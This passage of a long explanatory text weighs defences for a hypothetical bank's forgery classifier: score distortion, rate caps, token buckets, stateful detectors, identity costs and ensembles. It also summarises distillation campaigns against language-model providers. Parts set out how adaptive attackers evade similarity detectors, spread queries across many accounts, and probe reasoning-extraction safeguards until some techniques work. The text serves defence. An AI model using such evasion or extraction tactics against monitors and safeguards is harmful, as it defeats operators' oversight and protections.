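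*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that returns, for each input, scores calculated to point the attacker furthest from the right direction. It cut Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 within 1,000 queries from 99% to 31%. On an ImageNet network, the highest success rate of two adaptive attacks was 30%, compared with 36% for random factors and 41% for AAA. However, the defence moved an average of about 29 percentage points of probability between labels, so a customer who relied on the returned scores would often be misled too. The bank should apply its confidence threshold to the true score and distort only the copy it sends out.

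All these defences leave the label unchanged, so they do nothing against an attacker who ignores the scores. At best they raise the number of queries to what a label-only attack needs, which is now fairly low. An operator whose customers don't need scores can get the same protection by returning only the label.

### Turning queries into days

A daily cap converts queries into time. The table applies three caps to the counts above, for an attacker with a single account.

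| Attack | Queries | Days at 5 a day | Days at 20 a day | Days at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only attack of 2026, average | 180 | 36 | 9 | 1 |
| Estimating the direction from scores, average | 1,406 | 282 | 71 | 2 |
| Copying the larger logistic regression | 1,485 | 297 | 75 | 2 |
| Averaging out random factors, 10 repeats | 5,164 | 1,033 | 259 | 6 |
| Boundary Attack of 2018 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 100 |

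A cap of 1,000 queries per account per day would have delayed the Boundary Attack by over three months, but it barely delays the newest attack. An attacker with ten accounts can cut these delays to a tenth.

Some attacks also need fewer queries than the average. The attack by Liu and colleagues succeeded on 37% of photographs within 10 queries, or two days at 5 a day. A forger with many documents to choose from can start an attack on each and drop those that don't succeed quickly.

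A daily cap only delays a patient attacker, because it resets. A cap on the total number of attempts per applicant stops the attack once those attempts are used up. Based on the table of query counts, an attacker limited to five attempts would succeed about 20% of the time, however long they waited.

### The chance that one of several tries succeeds

Many forgers don't search methodically. They simply try again with another document. The earlier calculation for 20 independent tries at 5% works for any number of tries k and any chance of success p. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

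P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 34% | 81% | 98% |
| 4% | 18% | 56% | 87% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |

When p × k is small, the overall chance of success is close to p × k, so halving the number of tries helps about as much as halving the chance per try. Once the overall chance is near 100%, halving either one makes much less difference. At 8% per try, cutting the cap from 50 to 25 still leaves a forger an 88% chance. To keep that chance below 10%, the bank could allow only one attempt at 8% per try. To allow five, it would have to reduce the chance per try to about 2%.

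A forgery that has failed once tends to fail again, and resubmitting the same file always fails if the model has no randomness. Suppose half of all forgers have a printer good enough to pass 16% of the time and the other half never pass. The average chance per try is still 8%, but only 48% of forgers succeed within 20 tries, compared with 81% if every forger had an 8% chance on each try.

The attack by Liu and colleagues shows the same effect. Its success rate within 10 queries was 37%. If the tries were independent, the formula would predict 99% within 100 queries. The measured rate was 66%, because the attack succeeded on the easy photographs first and the difficult ones remained.

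Learning has the opposite effect, because each answer improves the next try. ADBA, an earlier label-only attack in the same tests, succeeded on 3.5% of photographs within 20 queries. Independent tries at that rate would succeed on 16% within 100 queries, but ADBA reached 49.5%. It used most of its first queries to locate the boundary. An operator who estimated the risk from the first 20 queries would therefore have set the cap too high. The safest way to choose a cap is to run an adaptive attack with exactly that many queries and count the successes.

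### When some queries cost more than others

So far we have counted all queries equally, but flagged queries usually do an attacker more harm. *Rewriting the Budget* gives the example of someone trying to get forbidden images past the filter on the social network X. According to the rules the researchers consulted in 2024, an account could make up to 2,400 posts a day, but the network suspended it after about 5 to 10 violations. About half the queries in existing label-only attacks get flagged, so the attacker would lose the account after about 20 posts, long before reaching the daily limit.

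If an account lasts for 10 violations, each flagged query uses up a tenth of an account. If the attacker opens a new account instead of waiting for the next day, each unflagged query uses up 1/2,400 of one. A flagged query therefore uses up 240 times as much of an account as an unflagged one. The table uses the medians from Debenedetti and colleagues to estimate how many accounts an attacker would lose at 10 violations each.

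| Attack | Queries | Flagged | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 328 | 244 | 25 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 96 |
| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 385 |

Attackers can adapt to these prices by making more queries but getting fewer of them flagged. To find where the filter starts flagging, an attacker can repeatedly halve the line between an accepted image and a forbidden one. With 1,000 positions on the line, this takes about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues instead start at the accepted end and move towards the forbidden image in small steps until the filter flags one. On average this takes about 500 unflagged queries and 1 flagged one. At X's prices, an unflagged query costs 1 unit and a flagged one costs 240, so halving costs 5 × 240 + 5 = 1,205 units and the small steps cost 500 + 240 = 740.

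*Rewriting the Budget* proposes a compromise between halving and small steps. If a flagged query uses c times as much of the attacker's budget as an unflagged one, the attacker tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way along the remaining line, starting from the accepted end. This is ordinary halving when c is 1, and it approaches the small steps as c grows. The paper found that with c = 1,000, halving uses about 2.5 times as much budget as this method.

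Avoiding flags can also use up more accounts than it saves. The version of HopSkipJump that Debenedetti and colleagues adapted made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries, but 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones. They estimate that this is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. In the X example, it costs only 240 times as much. There, 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, but the million unflagged queries made with them would use up about 400.

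An operator therefore needs both a suspension rule and a daily cap. A suspension rule alone doesn't limit unflagged queries, so an attacker can use as many of them as needed to avoid flagged ones. A daily cap as high as 2,400 queries, on its own, allows about 13 average runs of the newest attack every day.

### What a cap costs honest users

A strict cap affects only a few heavy users, because most people who open a bank account send one document. Suppose that, of the invented bank's 10,000 daily documents, 8,000 come from applicants who send one each, 1,000 from applicants who send two, and 1,000 from ten employers who open accounts for new staff and send 100 each. With a cap of 5 a day per sender, every ordinary applicant gets through, but 950 of the employers' documents have to wait. The cap affects about 0.1% of senders and 9.5% of documents, and each employer needs 20 days to send what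 it used to send in one.

Raising everyone's cap to 100 would solve the employers' problem but also give any forger 100 queries a day. The bank would do better to keep the low cap and give a higher one to employers it has checked. A criminal who broke into an employer's account would get the higher cap too, so the bank would have to watch those accounts more closely.

Suspensions also affect heavy users. The bank's model wrongly labels 5% of genuine documents as forged, so an employer who sends 100 a day will typically have about five flagged. If the bank suspended any sender with 10 flagged documents in a day, and the errors were independent, an honest employer would have about a 3% chance of suspension each day. With ten such employers, the bank would suspend one every three or four days on average. With a limit of five, it would suspend more than half of them on a typical day.

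A cap on attempts can also shut out people with poor equipment. Suppose the bank allows three photographs per applicant, and 2% of the 9,900 honest applicants have a phone camera that makes the model refuse them 60% of the time. If the refusals are independent, about 43 of these 198 people will be refused all three times. The refusals are probably correlated, since the same lens takes every photograph, so the real number would be higher. The bank could send these applications to staff after the third refusal, at $5 each, instead of closing them.

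The cap doesn't change the model's accuracy. A passport gets the same label and score whether its sender has submitted one document that day or four. On honest documents, the bank's coverage stays at 85% and its selective risk at 1%, however strict the cap is. The 950 delayed documents don't count as rejections, because the model hasn't seen them yet. It will decide about 85% of them when their turn comes.

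## Enforcing a limit against many accounts

The employers who send the hypothetical bank 100 documents a day are willing to identify themselves to get a higher cap. A forger with 20 accounts tries to pass as 20 people, and a cap slows the forger only if the bank can tell that one person controls all the accounts.

### How a limiter counts

The simplest limiter adds up each account's queries and starts again from zero at midnight. With a cap of 5 a day, someone can send five documents just before midnight and five just after. A token bucket prevents this. Each account holds credits, which engineers call tokens, and every query uses one up. Credits come back at a steady rate r until the account holds its maximum, B. When a query arrives, the system calculates

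credits = smaller of B and (credits left last time + r × time since then).

If the account has at least one credit, the system answers the query and deducts one. Otherwise it refuses or delays the query. It needs to store only two numbers per account, the credits left and the time of the last update.

Suppose the bank sets B at 5 and returns one credit every six hours. The table shows what happens to a forger who starts with a full allowance.

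| Time | Credits available | Documents sent | Checked | Refused | Credits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 15:00 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 18:00 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 09:00 next day | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An account can get at most B + r × t answers in t days, here 9 in the first 24 hours and 125 in 30 days. Raising B helps people who send several documents at once, while r determines how many answers a patient sender gets in the long run. If the bank runs its check on ten servers, they have to share one record of credits, because ten separate records would allow up to ten times as many queries.

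The credits can also represent the cost of computation. With the cascade described earlier, a document costs the bank 2 cents if the two small models agree and 12 cents if the large model has to run too. Someone who wants to run up the bill would send only documents that make the small models disagree. An allowance of 24 cents a day would cover 12 documents on which the small models agree, but only two on which they disagree. This kind of cap matters more for language models than for classifiers, since one answer may be a sentence long and another many pages. The cost isn't known until the answer is finished, so the service can deduct the most the answer could cost and then refund the rest.

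### Whom the limiter counts

A limiter restricts each identity separately, so a forger with n accounts can get n × (B + r × t) answers in t days. At the bank's settings, the label-only attack, with an average of 180 queries, would take one account 44 days. Twenty accounts could finish it in a day, with nine queries each. The forger loses no information by splitting the work, because the model gives the same answer to a query from any account.

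In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur gave the name Sybil attack to one party posing as many. He argued that this is nearly always possible unless a central authority vouches for identities. If an operator can't link the identities that one person uses, limiting the retries on each identity doesn't limit that person's total.

The bank would like to apply its limit to each person, but it doesn't know who an applicant is until they pass the document check. Before then, it can apply the limit only to weaker identifiers such as a phone number, device, payment card or network address. Honest people often share a network address, since a mobile operator may put thousands of customers behind one, and an attacker can switch to a different address.

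### The copying of language models

The best field evidence on many-account attacks comes from companies that sell access to language models. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models, but a rival can do it without permission, which is a form of model extraction. The most valuable answers include the reasoning the model writes out before its final answer.

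In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

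Later campaigns varied widely in how thinly they spread their requests across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes four of the campaigns in the table. The fifth targeted OpenAI, and its counts come from The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Period | Requests per account per day |
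|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | 1 day | about 860 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | 282 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 20 days | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 10 days | 6 |
| Extraction attempts at OpenAI | over 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 days | 2 |

With a cap of 20 requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed 150,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of 3,500. On these averages, the cap would not have affected the last three campaigns, but it would have restricted the many honest users who send more than 20 requests a day. The OpenAI campaign averaged four requests per user, so a cap low enough to stop it would have made the service useless to everyone else. OpenAI later traced related prompts to a cluster of more than 15,000 users.

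Bans had limited effect for the same reason. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and it disguised the nearly 5,000 accounts in the first with home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some resellers also use stolen access keys, so a limiter counts their requests against the legitimate customers who own the keys.

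These counts come from the companies whose models the campaigns targeted, and those companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic also used its February findings to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI attributed only a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot and was unsure whether a single actor was behind all of it. It also said the attempts were "not necessarily successful". The numbers of accounts are probably more reliable than the claims about who ran them, and they matter more for setting a limit.

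In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation reached similar conclusions in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. According to the advisory, the six spread requests over the US AI companies' own services, cloud providers and resellers, and switch automatically to another route when one closes. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which lowers the cost.

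The agencies recommend that providers detect unusual prompts, accounts and networks, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share information with each other. Sharing matters because each provider sees only part of a campaign that spreads across several. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the warning signs, including use around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, and accounts that behave alike. The agencies also want providers to verify identities more strictly.

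If a provider secretly alters its answers to suspected copiers, an honest customer mistaken for one gets worse answers without knowing why, so the provider may never hear about the mistake. A refusal doesn't have this drawback.

### What reduced the copying

A month later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the amount of data copiers harvested had fallen by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, this figure refers to the rate at which copiers extract reasoning tokens.

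The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three groups of measures:

- **Restrictions on moving reasoning between accounts.** Copiers had been saving Claude's encrypted reasoning from one session and getting the model to write it out in another.
- **A two-stage classifier** that recognises and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The reported false-positive rate, below 0.1%, belongs to this classifier.
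- **Penalties for persistent abusers**, including bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries.

Only the penalties include a cap. Anthropic gives one figure for the combined effect, so it is hard to tell how much the caps alone contributed to the fall. The figure also covers only reasoning, and a copier can still train on ordinary answers.

The false-positive rate is low, but a large service could still flag many honest users. If the rate refers to requests, up to 1,000 of every million ordinary requests would trigger the classifier. If one request in a thousand were an extraction attempt and the classifier caught them all, up to half of the blocked requests would still come from honest users, some of whom might pay for them. The measures also have other drawbacks. Anthropic warns on a help page that customers may have to adjust software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation,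 and says it has turned away significant revenue.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a similar improvement in an internal test in which automated attackers adapted to the defence. On average, the attackers succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra, which had older safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, which had newer ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed, so the test can't separate their effects. At these rates, July's 16,000 requests would have yielded about 8,640 pieces of reasoning with the older model and safeguards and 32 with the newer ones. That drop is far larger than any tolerable cap on accounts making four requests each could have produced.

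### Detectors that remember earlier queries

Anthropic found many of the campaigns by looking across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts form a pattern. Researchers had already proposed a similar way to detect attacks on image classifiers. A query-based attack submits many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. A stateful detector stores past queries and uses three steps to find such sequences.

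1. **Fingerprint.** The detector reduces each new image to a short code or list of numbers that barely changes when the image changes slightly.
2. **Compare.** It measures how close the new fingerprint is to those in its history.
3. **Flag.** If the match is closer than a threshold, it treats the query as part of an attack. The operator can then reject the query, suspend the account or return a false answer.

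Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this defence in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They trained a neural network to produce the fingerprints, kept a separate history for each account, and flagged a query if its average distance from the 50 nearest earlier ones was too small. They set the threshold so that the defence would flag about 0.1% of ordinary images. They also described how an attacker could get round it by disguising the queries so that they look less alike but still produce useful answers.

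A detector that keeps a separate history for each account also has to start again whenever an attacker opens a new one. If it needs 50 earlier queries to compare against, it can't flag anything before the 51st, so a forger who switches accounts every 50 queries needs 4 accounts for an attack of 180 queries and 29 for one of 1,406. Attacks also take far fewer queries than they did in 2019, and the newest label-only attack often succeeds before the 51st.

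*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) fixed both weaknesses. It rounds an image's colour values, cuts the image into overlapping strips of pixels, converts each strip into a code and keeps 50 of the codes. It flags an image that shares more than 25 codes with any earlier image, whichever account sent it, so a single close match is enough and changing accounts doesn't help. In its designers' tests, it detected all eight attacks, often after a handful of queries, and no attack succeeded when it rejected every query it flagged.

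Feng, Hooda and colleagues re-tested *Blacklight* and similar detectors in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). Their adaptive attackers used the detector's rejections to learn how similar two queries could be, then kept their queries just different enough to avoid rejection. Adding this strategy to six common attacks raised the success rate against recent detectors from almost 0% to almost 100% on several image datasets, within a reasonable number of queries.

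One developer that Anthropic investigated sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting a model's reasoning. The safeguards rejected the vast majority, but some techniques worked, and the developer used those in a larger campaign. Rejections give an attacker information, just as labels do. An operator can hide rejections by returning plausible but false answers, but these may mislead honest users.

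Stricter thresholds don't solve the problem, because they also catch more honest users. In a separate theoretical paper from 2023, Hooda and colleagues derived upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch at a given false-alarm rate. A newer detector, described by Park, McLaughlin and Alouani in *Mind the Gap* (2025), compares the changes from one query to the next instead of the queries themselves, because an attack's changes tend to follow a recognisable pattern. It did better than earlier detectors, even against attackers who knew about it. But the designers of those earlier detectors had also reported good results against such attackers, so a test by other researchers would be better evidence.

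### What a detector would do at the bank

Similarity is a poorer clue at the invented bank than for photographs of animals and cars. All passports from one country share a layout, so two strangers' documents may have similar fingerprints. The bank could compare only the parts that differ, such as the portrait and the name. But when the bank asks an honest applicant to retake a photograph because of glare, the applicant sends nearly the same picture twice, and a detector that flags a single close match would flag the retry.

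A longer history also produces more false alarms. Suppose two unrelated documents have a one in ten million chance of matching by accident. If the detector receives 10,000 documents a day and compares each with the previous 10,000, about 0.1% will match one of them, causing 10 false alarms a day. With a 30-day history of 300,000 documents, there would be almost 300 a day.

Clearing the history reduces false alarms but lets a patient attacker avoid detection. If the bank cleared it every night, a forger who sent one version a day would never match a stored one. The average label-only attack would then take 180 days, but the newest attack succeeded on about a fifth of photographs within five queries, so some forgers would need less than a week. Clearing the history weekly would spread those five queries over five weeks. Banks may also be legally limited in how long they can keep applicants'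 images, although they could store the codes instead.

### A cap or a detector

Unlike a detector, a cap has no similarity threshold for an attacker to learn. A forger who knows that the bank allows five attempts still gets only five, however well the documents are disguised. The bank can also predict whom the cap will inconvenience, because the cap depends only on how much people send. A detector's false alarms depend on what the documents look like, so they may fall mostly on people from one country or with one kind of phone.

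The cap is weak because it relies on identities. If a forger spreads 180 versions of one passport over 36 accounts, no account exceeds a cap of five attempts. A detector with a history shared across accounts would compare all 180. The detector therefore works best against the simple strategy of reusing one image across many accounts, while the cap works best against a forger who can disguise the images but can't get many accounts.

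Neither comparing queries nor capping their number does much against a transfer attack that succeeds on its first query, because there is no earlier query to compare it with and one attempt is within any cap.

Suppose an adaptive forger has 20 accounts with five attempts each. The bank could measure what a detector adds to its cap by counting how many versions get through with the cap alone, and then with the detector added.

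### What a new account costs

If an operator can't stop people from opening many accounts, it can make each one more expensive:

identity cost per query = cost of an identity ÷ queries it provides before a cap or ban stops it.

If every new account at a language-model company had cost its owner $10, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February findings would have cost $240,000, or 1.5 cents per exchange. The 4,000 users behind the attempts at OpenAI would have paid $40,000, or $2.50 per request. Spreading requests thinly across accounts helps an attacker avoid notice, but it also makes the price of an account matter far more. An operator can exploit this by setting a low cap on new accounts and raising it once an account has a record of normal use.

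Identity checks are the most direct way to make it harder to run many accounts. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when its systems detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the trouble, but it also misses attackers who behave normally.

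The check is itself a classifier that makes mistakes. At the error rates in the US government test described earlier, a fraudster would need about 114 forgeries for each identity that Microblink's software accepted and about seven for each that Incode's accepted, if the attempts were independent. Both products also refused some genuine documents. A fraudster can get round both by using a stolen genuine document or paying someone else to apply.

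The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official proof of identity. Others, such as a journalist's source or someone hiding from an abusive partner, may have good reason not to hand over their documents. Requiring documents excludes fewer people at a bank, where applicants need them anyway.

**Deposits** work without documents. The operator takes a sum when someone opens an account and returns it after a period of normal use. Suppose the bank asks for $20 and keeps it if the application turns out to be a forgery. A forger who fails 95% of the time, as in the earlier example, would lose an average of $19 per attempt, which would raise the cost of each verified account from $1,000 to $1,380.

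But the bank's model also labels 495 genuine documents a day as forged when it decides every case alone. The bank couldn't justify taking those applicants' money, so it could keep a deposit only after a person had confirmed the forgery. A deposit also shuts out people who can't spare $20, and many people opening their first bank account have no card to pay with. If a fraudster pays with a stolen card, the cardholder or the card's issuer bears the loss.

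**Proof of work** requires applicants to use computing power. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed it in 1992 to deter junk email. The service sends a random challenge, and the applicant's device must find a number that, when combined with the challenge and put through a scrambling function, gives a result that starts with a required run of zeros. The only known method is to try numbers until one works, but the service can check the answer with a single calculation.

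If the result must start with 28 binary zeros, the device needs about 268 million tries on average. A laptop making 10 million tries a second would take about 27 seconds, an old phone making 1 million would take four and a half minutes, and a forger's graphics card making 5 billion would take a twentieth of a second. The card could do the work for about 1.6 million new accounts a day. Functions that need a lot of memory narrow the gap but don't close it. Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in 2004 that proof of work would fail against junk email, partly because spammers use other people's hijacked computers. Requiring enough work to stop them would also stop some legitimate senders.

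For an account at the bank, proof of work would therefore burden people with old phones more than forgers. It suits services where each query is worth very little, such as a public search page, because even a little computation can then cost an attacker more than the query is worth.

If applicants fail the check, can't pay a deposit or have a slow phone, the bank can let them bring their documents to a branch or speak to staff on a video call. At three minutes and $5 a case, 200 applicants a day would cost $1,000 and take 10 hours of staff time. Forgers could use the same route, but few could send 20 different people to a branch as cheaply as they open 20 accounts online.

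## Using the three together

A forger who opens accounts online pays for each new identity and gets a few tries with it. The rate limit caps the number of tries, and the threshold and the ensemble make each try less likely to succeed. The hypothetical bank can compare all three defences by how much the forger must spend per accepted forgery.

### What an accepted forgery costs the forger

Suppose that a fresh identity costs the forger $20, which covers an image of a fake document, a phone number and an email address, and that the bank allows five tries with each. This forger works more cheaply than the earlier one, who paid $50 per attempt. If a try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the retry formula gives the chance that an identity succeeds, and

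cost per accepted forgery = $20 ÷ (1 − (1 − p)⁵).

If the undefended model accepts 20% of the forger's documents, all five tries fail with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. The other 67% of identities succeed, so an accepted forgery costs $20 ÷ 0.67, or about $30. A threshold that cuts the acceptance rate per document to 8% raises that cost to $59.

Suppose the bank also requires a second, equally strong model to accept the document. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the joint-failure formula puts the chance that a try succeeds at 0.08² + 0.5 × 0.08 × 0.92, or 4.3%, and the cost of an accepted forgery rises to $101. If the errors were independent, only 0.64% of tries would succeed, and the cost would be $633.

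| Defence | Success per try | Success per identity | Cost with five tries | Cost with one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None except the cap | 20% | 67% | $30 | $100 |
| Threshold | 8% | 34% | $59 | $250 |
| Threshold and second model, ρ = 0.5 | 4.3% | 20% | $101 | $463 |
| Threshold and second model, ρ = 0 | 0.64% | 3.2% | $633 | $3,125 |

Without a cap, the forger could keep using one identity until a try succeeded, and the identity cost would be $20 in every row. The cap also has more effect when the other defences are strong. Cutting it from five tries to one multiplies the identity cost by 3.4 in the first row and by 4.9 in the last.

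Judging by real prices, $20 is plausible but perhaps low. Biometric Update's *A big-box retail version of synthetic ID has shaken some* describes OnlyFake, a website that sold images of fake identity cards for $15 each. Journalists at 404 Media used one to pass the identity check of OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the site's creator sold more than 10,000 digital fake IDs and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, or at most $120 each. At $120 per identity, every cost in the table would be six times higher.

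The forger compares these costs with what an account earns. Techlusive's *How AI deepfake scam used Aadhaar to take loans without victims knowing* (2026) reports on a gang in India that took out personal loans in other people's names, usually of 25,000 to 50,000 rupees (about $280 to $560 at 90 rupees to the dollar). Bureau of AI's *Gurugram brothers arrested for allegedly using AI editing tools* describes more than 70 loans worth over 10 million rupees in total, or roughly $1,600 each.

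A forger who expects $280 to $560 per account would profit at a cost of $101 but lose money at $633, so the correlation between the two models could determine whether the fraud is profitable. A forger who expects $1,600 would profit in every row of the five-try column.

### How the defences affect one another

The table assumes that staff catch every forgery the models send them. If 30% of the forger's documents go to staff, and staff wrongly accept 5% of those, they let through 1.5% of everything the forger submits. With correlated models, the forger's cost per accepted forgery then falls from $101 to $77. With independent models, it falls from $633 to $195, because most of the accepted forgeries are now ones that staff let through.

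Combining the defences also gives reviewers more work. On an ordinary day, the bank's threshold sends 1,500 documents to staff, and disagreement between the two correlated models would send 475. Some documents would be in both groups, so the combined queue would be between 1,500 and 1,975, while the bank's 13 reviewers can handle 1,560. If staff hurried and their accuracy fell to 85%, they would accept 4.5% of the forger's tries, and the $633 would fall to $86. Adding a second model can therefore weaken the system if the bank doesn't also hire more reviewers.

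The forger also learns something from each answer. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁵, or 32, possibilities. If the forger can tell an instant refusal from a delay for human review, each answer has three possible values, and five answers can distinguish up to 3⁵, or 243. A delay helps the forger because it means the document came close to passing. The bank could hide the difference by delaying refusals too, which would inconvenience only the applicants it refuses.

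Facebook's spam detection used a similar delay. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of four layers. The first layers block attacks that rely on many attempts, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. Spammers find it hard to work out what gave them away because the final answer combines several layers and is delayed.

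The cap also makes randomness more useful. Measuring one document's score to within 5% took about 110 repeats to average out the random factors described earlier. At five tries per identity, that would take 22 identities, or $440. Without a cap, the repeats would cost almost nothing.

An ensemble also needs the rate limit because it runs several models on each document. If the bank's servers can run 30,000 model checks a day, they can process 30,000 documents with one model but only 10,000 with three. The bank receives 10,000 on a normal day, so with three models even a small surge in submissions would delay honest applicants.

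Refused documents may also alert the bank to an attack. Eykholt and colleagues point out that even the stealthiest query-based attacks cause a few hundred flagged queries, plenty to make defenders suspicious. The bank would have to look at refusals across all accounts, since each identity has at most five.

Some defences interfere with each other inside the model. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such interactions, cites evidence that adversarial training can make a model more likely to leak private data and treat groups unfairly. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) proposes a procedure for predicting conflicts before building the system. The procedure includes checking whether one defence affects a risk that the other is meant to reduce, and it breaks combinations of three or more defences into pairs.

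Checking components in pairs takes little effort and can rule out bad combinations, but it can miss problems that appear only in the full system. For example, the correlations between each pair of models' failures don't determine how often three models fail together. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, the system refused many harmless requests that no safeguard had refused alone.

### The attack that passes all three

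A high-confidence transfer attack can defeat all three defences at once. The forger prepares the document on substitute models, raises its score well above the likely threshold, and checks that several substitutes accept it. The real models then all give the same wrong answer with high confidence, so staff never see the document. The forger needs only one or two queries, so the rate limit has no effect.

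Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, demonstrated the transfer part on Gmail. Gmail used a model called Magika to identify each attachment's file type and send the file to a suitable malware scanner, so a misidentified file went to the wrong scanner. Google had published the model, so Nasr and colleagues could attack an exact copy. Changing 13 bytes per file fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and the files still worked.

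They then tested how well attacks would work if Google kept the real model secret. Attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time when prepared on a separately trained substitute with the same design. Preparing the attack on more substitutes brought the success rate close to that of a direct attack. The preparation didn't require sending anything to Gmail.

Standard defences, such as retraining the model with different random choices, did not lower attackers' success rate enough. Nasr and colleagues then developed their own defence, which Google has deployed. They assumed that attackers know how the defence works except for a few secrets, as with a cipher. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time, a large improvement. But an attacker with five independent tries at 20% would still succeed 67% of the time, so a defence against transfer still needs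 a cap on attempts.

A forger who can't build a substitute can pay for a search instead. The label-only attack that averages 180 queries would use 36 identities at the bank, costing $720. For a single account, retrying blindly is cheaper, at $101. But if the search finds an alteration that works on every later forgery, the cost per account, including a fresh identity for each, falls to $100 for nine accounts and about $27 for a hundred. The bank should therefore look for the same alteration in different applications and retrain its models when it finds one.

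### What else helps

Adversarial training helps against transfer attacks, and in Alatawi's tests it helped far more than adding models. But if all the models rely on evidence that is easy to fake, faking it is still the easiest way to get past the check.

Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, measured the least effort needed to disguise a phishing website. Their data rated 11,055 websites as suspicious, neutral or legitimate on each of 30 features. They scored every possible change by effort, with one unit for a change an attacker can make within a day and four units for one that takes weeks, such as building up visitor traffic.

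One study compared four classifiers, three of which were ensembles of decision trees. Their accuracy on ordinary data ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median cost of getting past each one was 2 units. About 80% or more of the changes affected just three features that cost little to change. The median was still 2 units with a set of eight features that were mostly hard to fake, because the set included the website's security certificate, which anyone can get free.

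Allagan and colleagues also prove that a better classifier can't raise the cost of evasion as long as a large share of sites can pass with one low-cost change. The proof assumes that this share exists for every classifier, so the experiment is stronger evidence. Allagan and colleagues chose the costs themselves, but they report that scaling them all up or down left the pattern unchanged.

This gives the bank another reason to add evidence from a different source rather than a second model that looks at the same photograph. Besides reading the passport's chip, it could ask for a small payment from an existing account in the applicant's name. A forger would then need a hijacked account as well as a convincing image.

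The bank can also reduce what an accepted forgery earns. If each one costs the forger $101, the forger makes no profit from a new account that can borrow or withdraw at most $100 in its first weeks. An initial credit limit of $2,000 would cover the cost of about 20 accepted forgeries. The low limit works against every kind of forgery, including the high-confidence transfer attack, as long as the bank uses those weeks to check the account, though honest customers would have to wait for a larger limit. OWASP similarly recommends human checkpoints before AI agents take irreversible steps.

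### What real attackers do

Most known attackers use simpler methods than transfer attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched incident records, as described at the start, and found no real case that relied on mathematically optimised alterations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't normally query those systems, and simple changes that need no knowledge of the model are easier to make.

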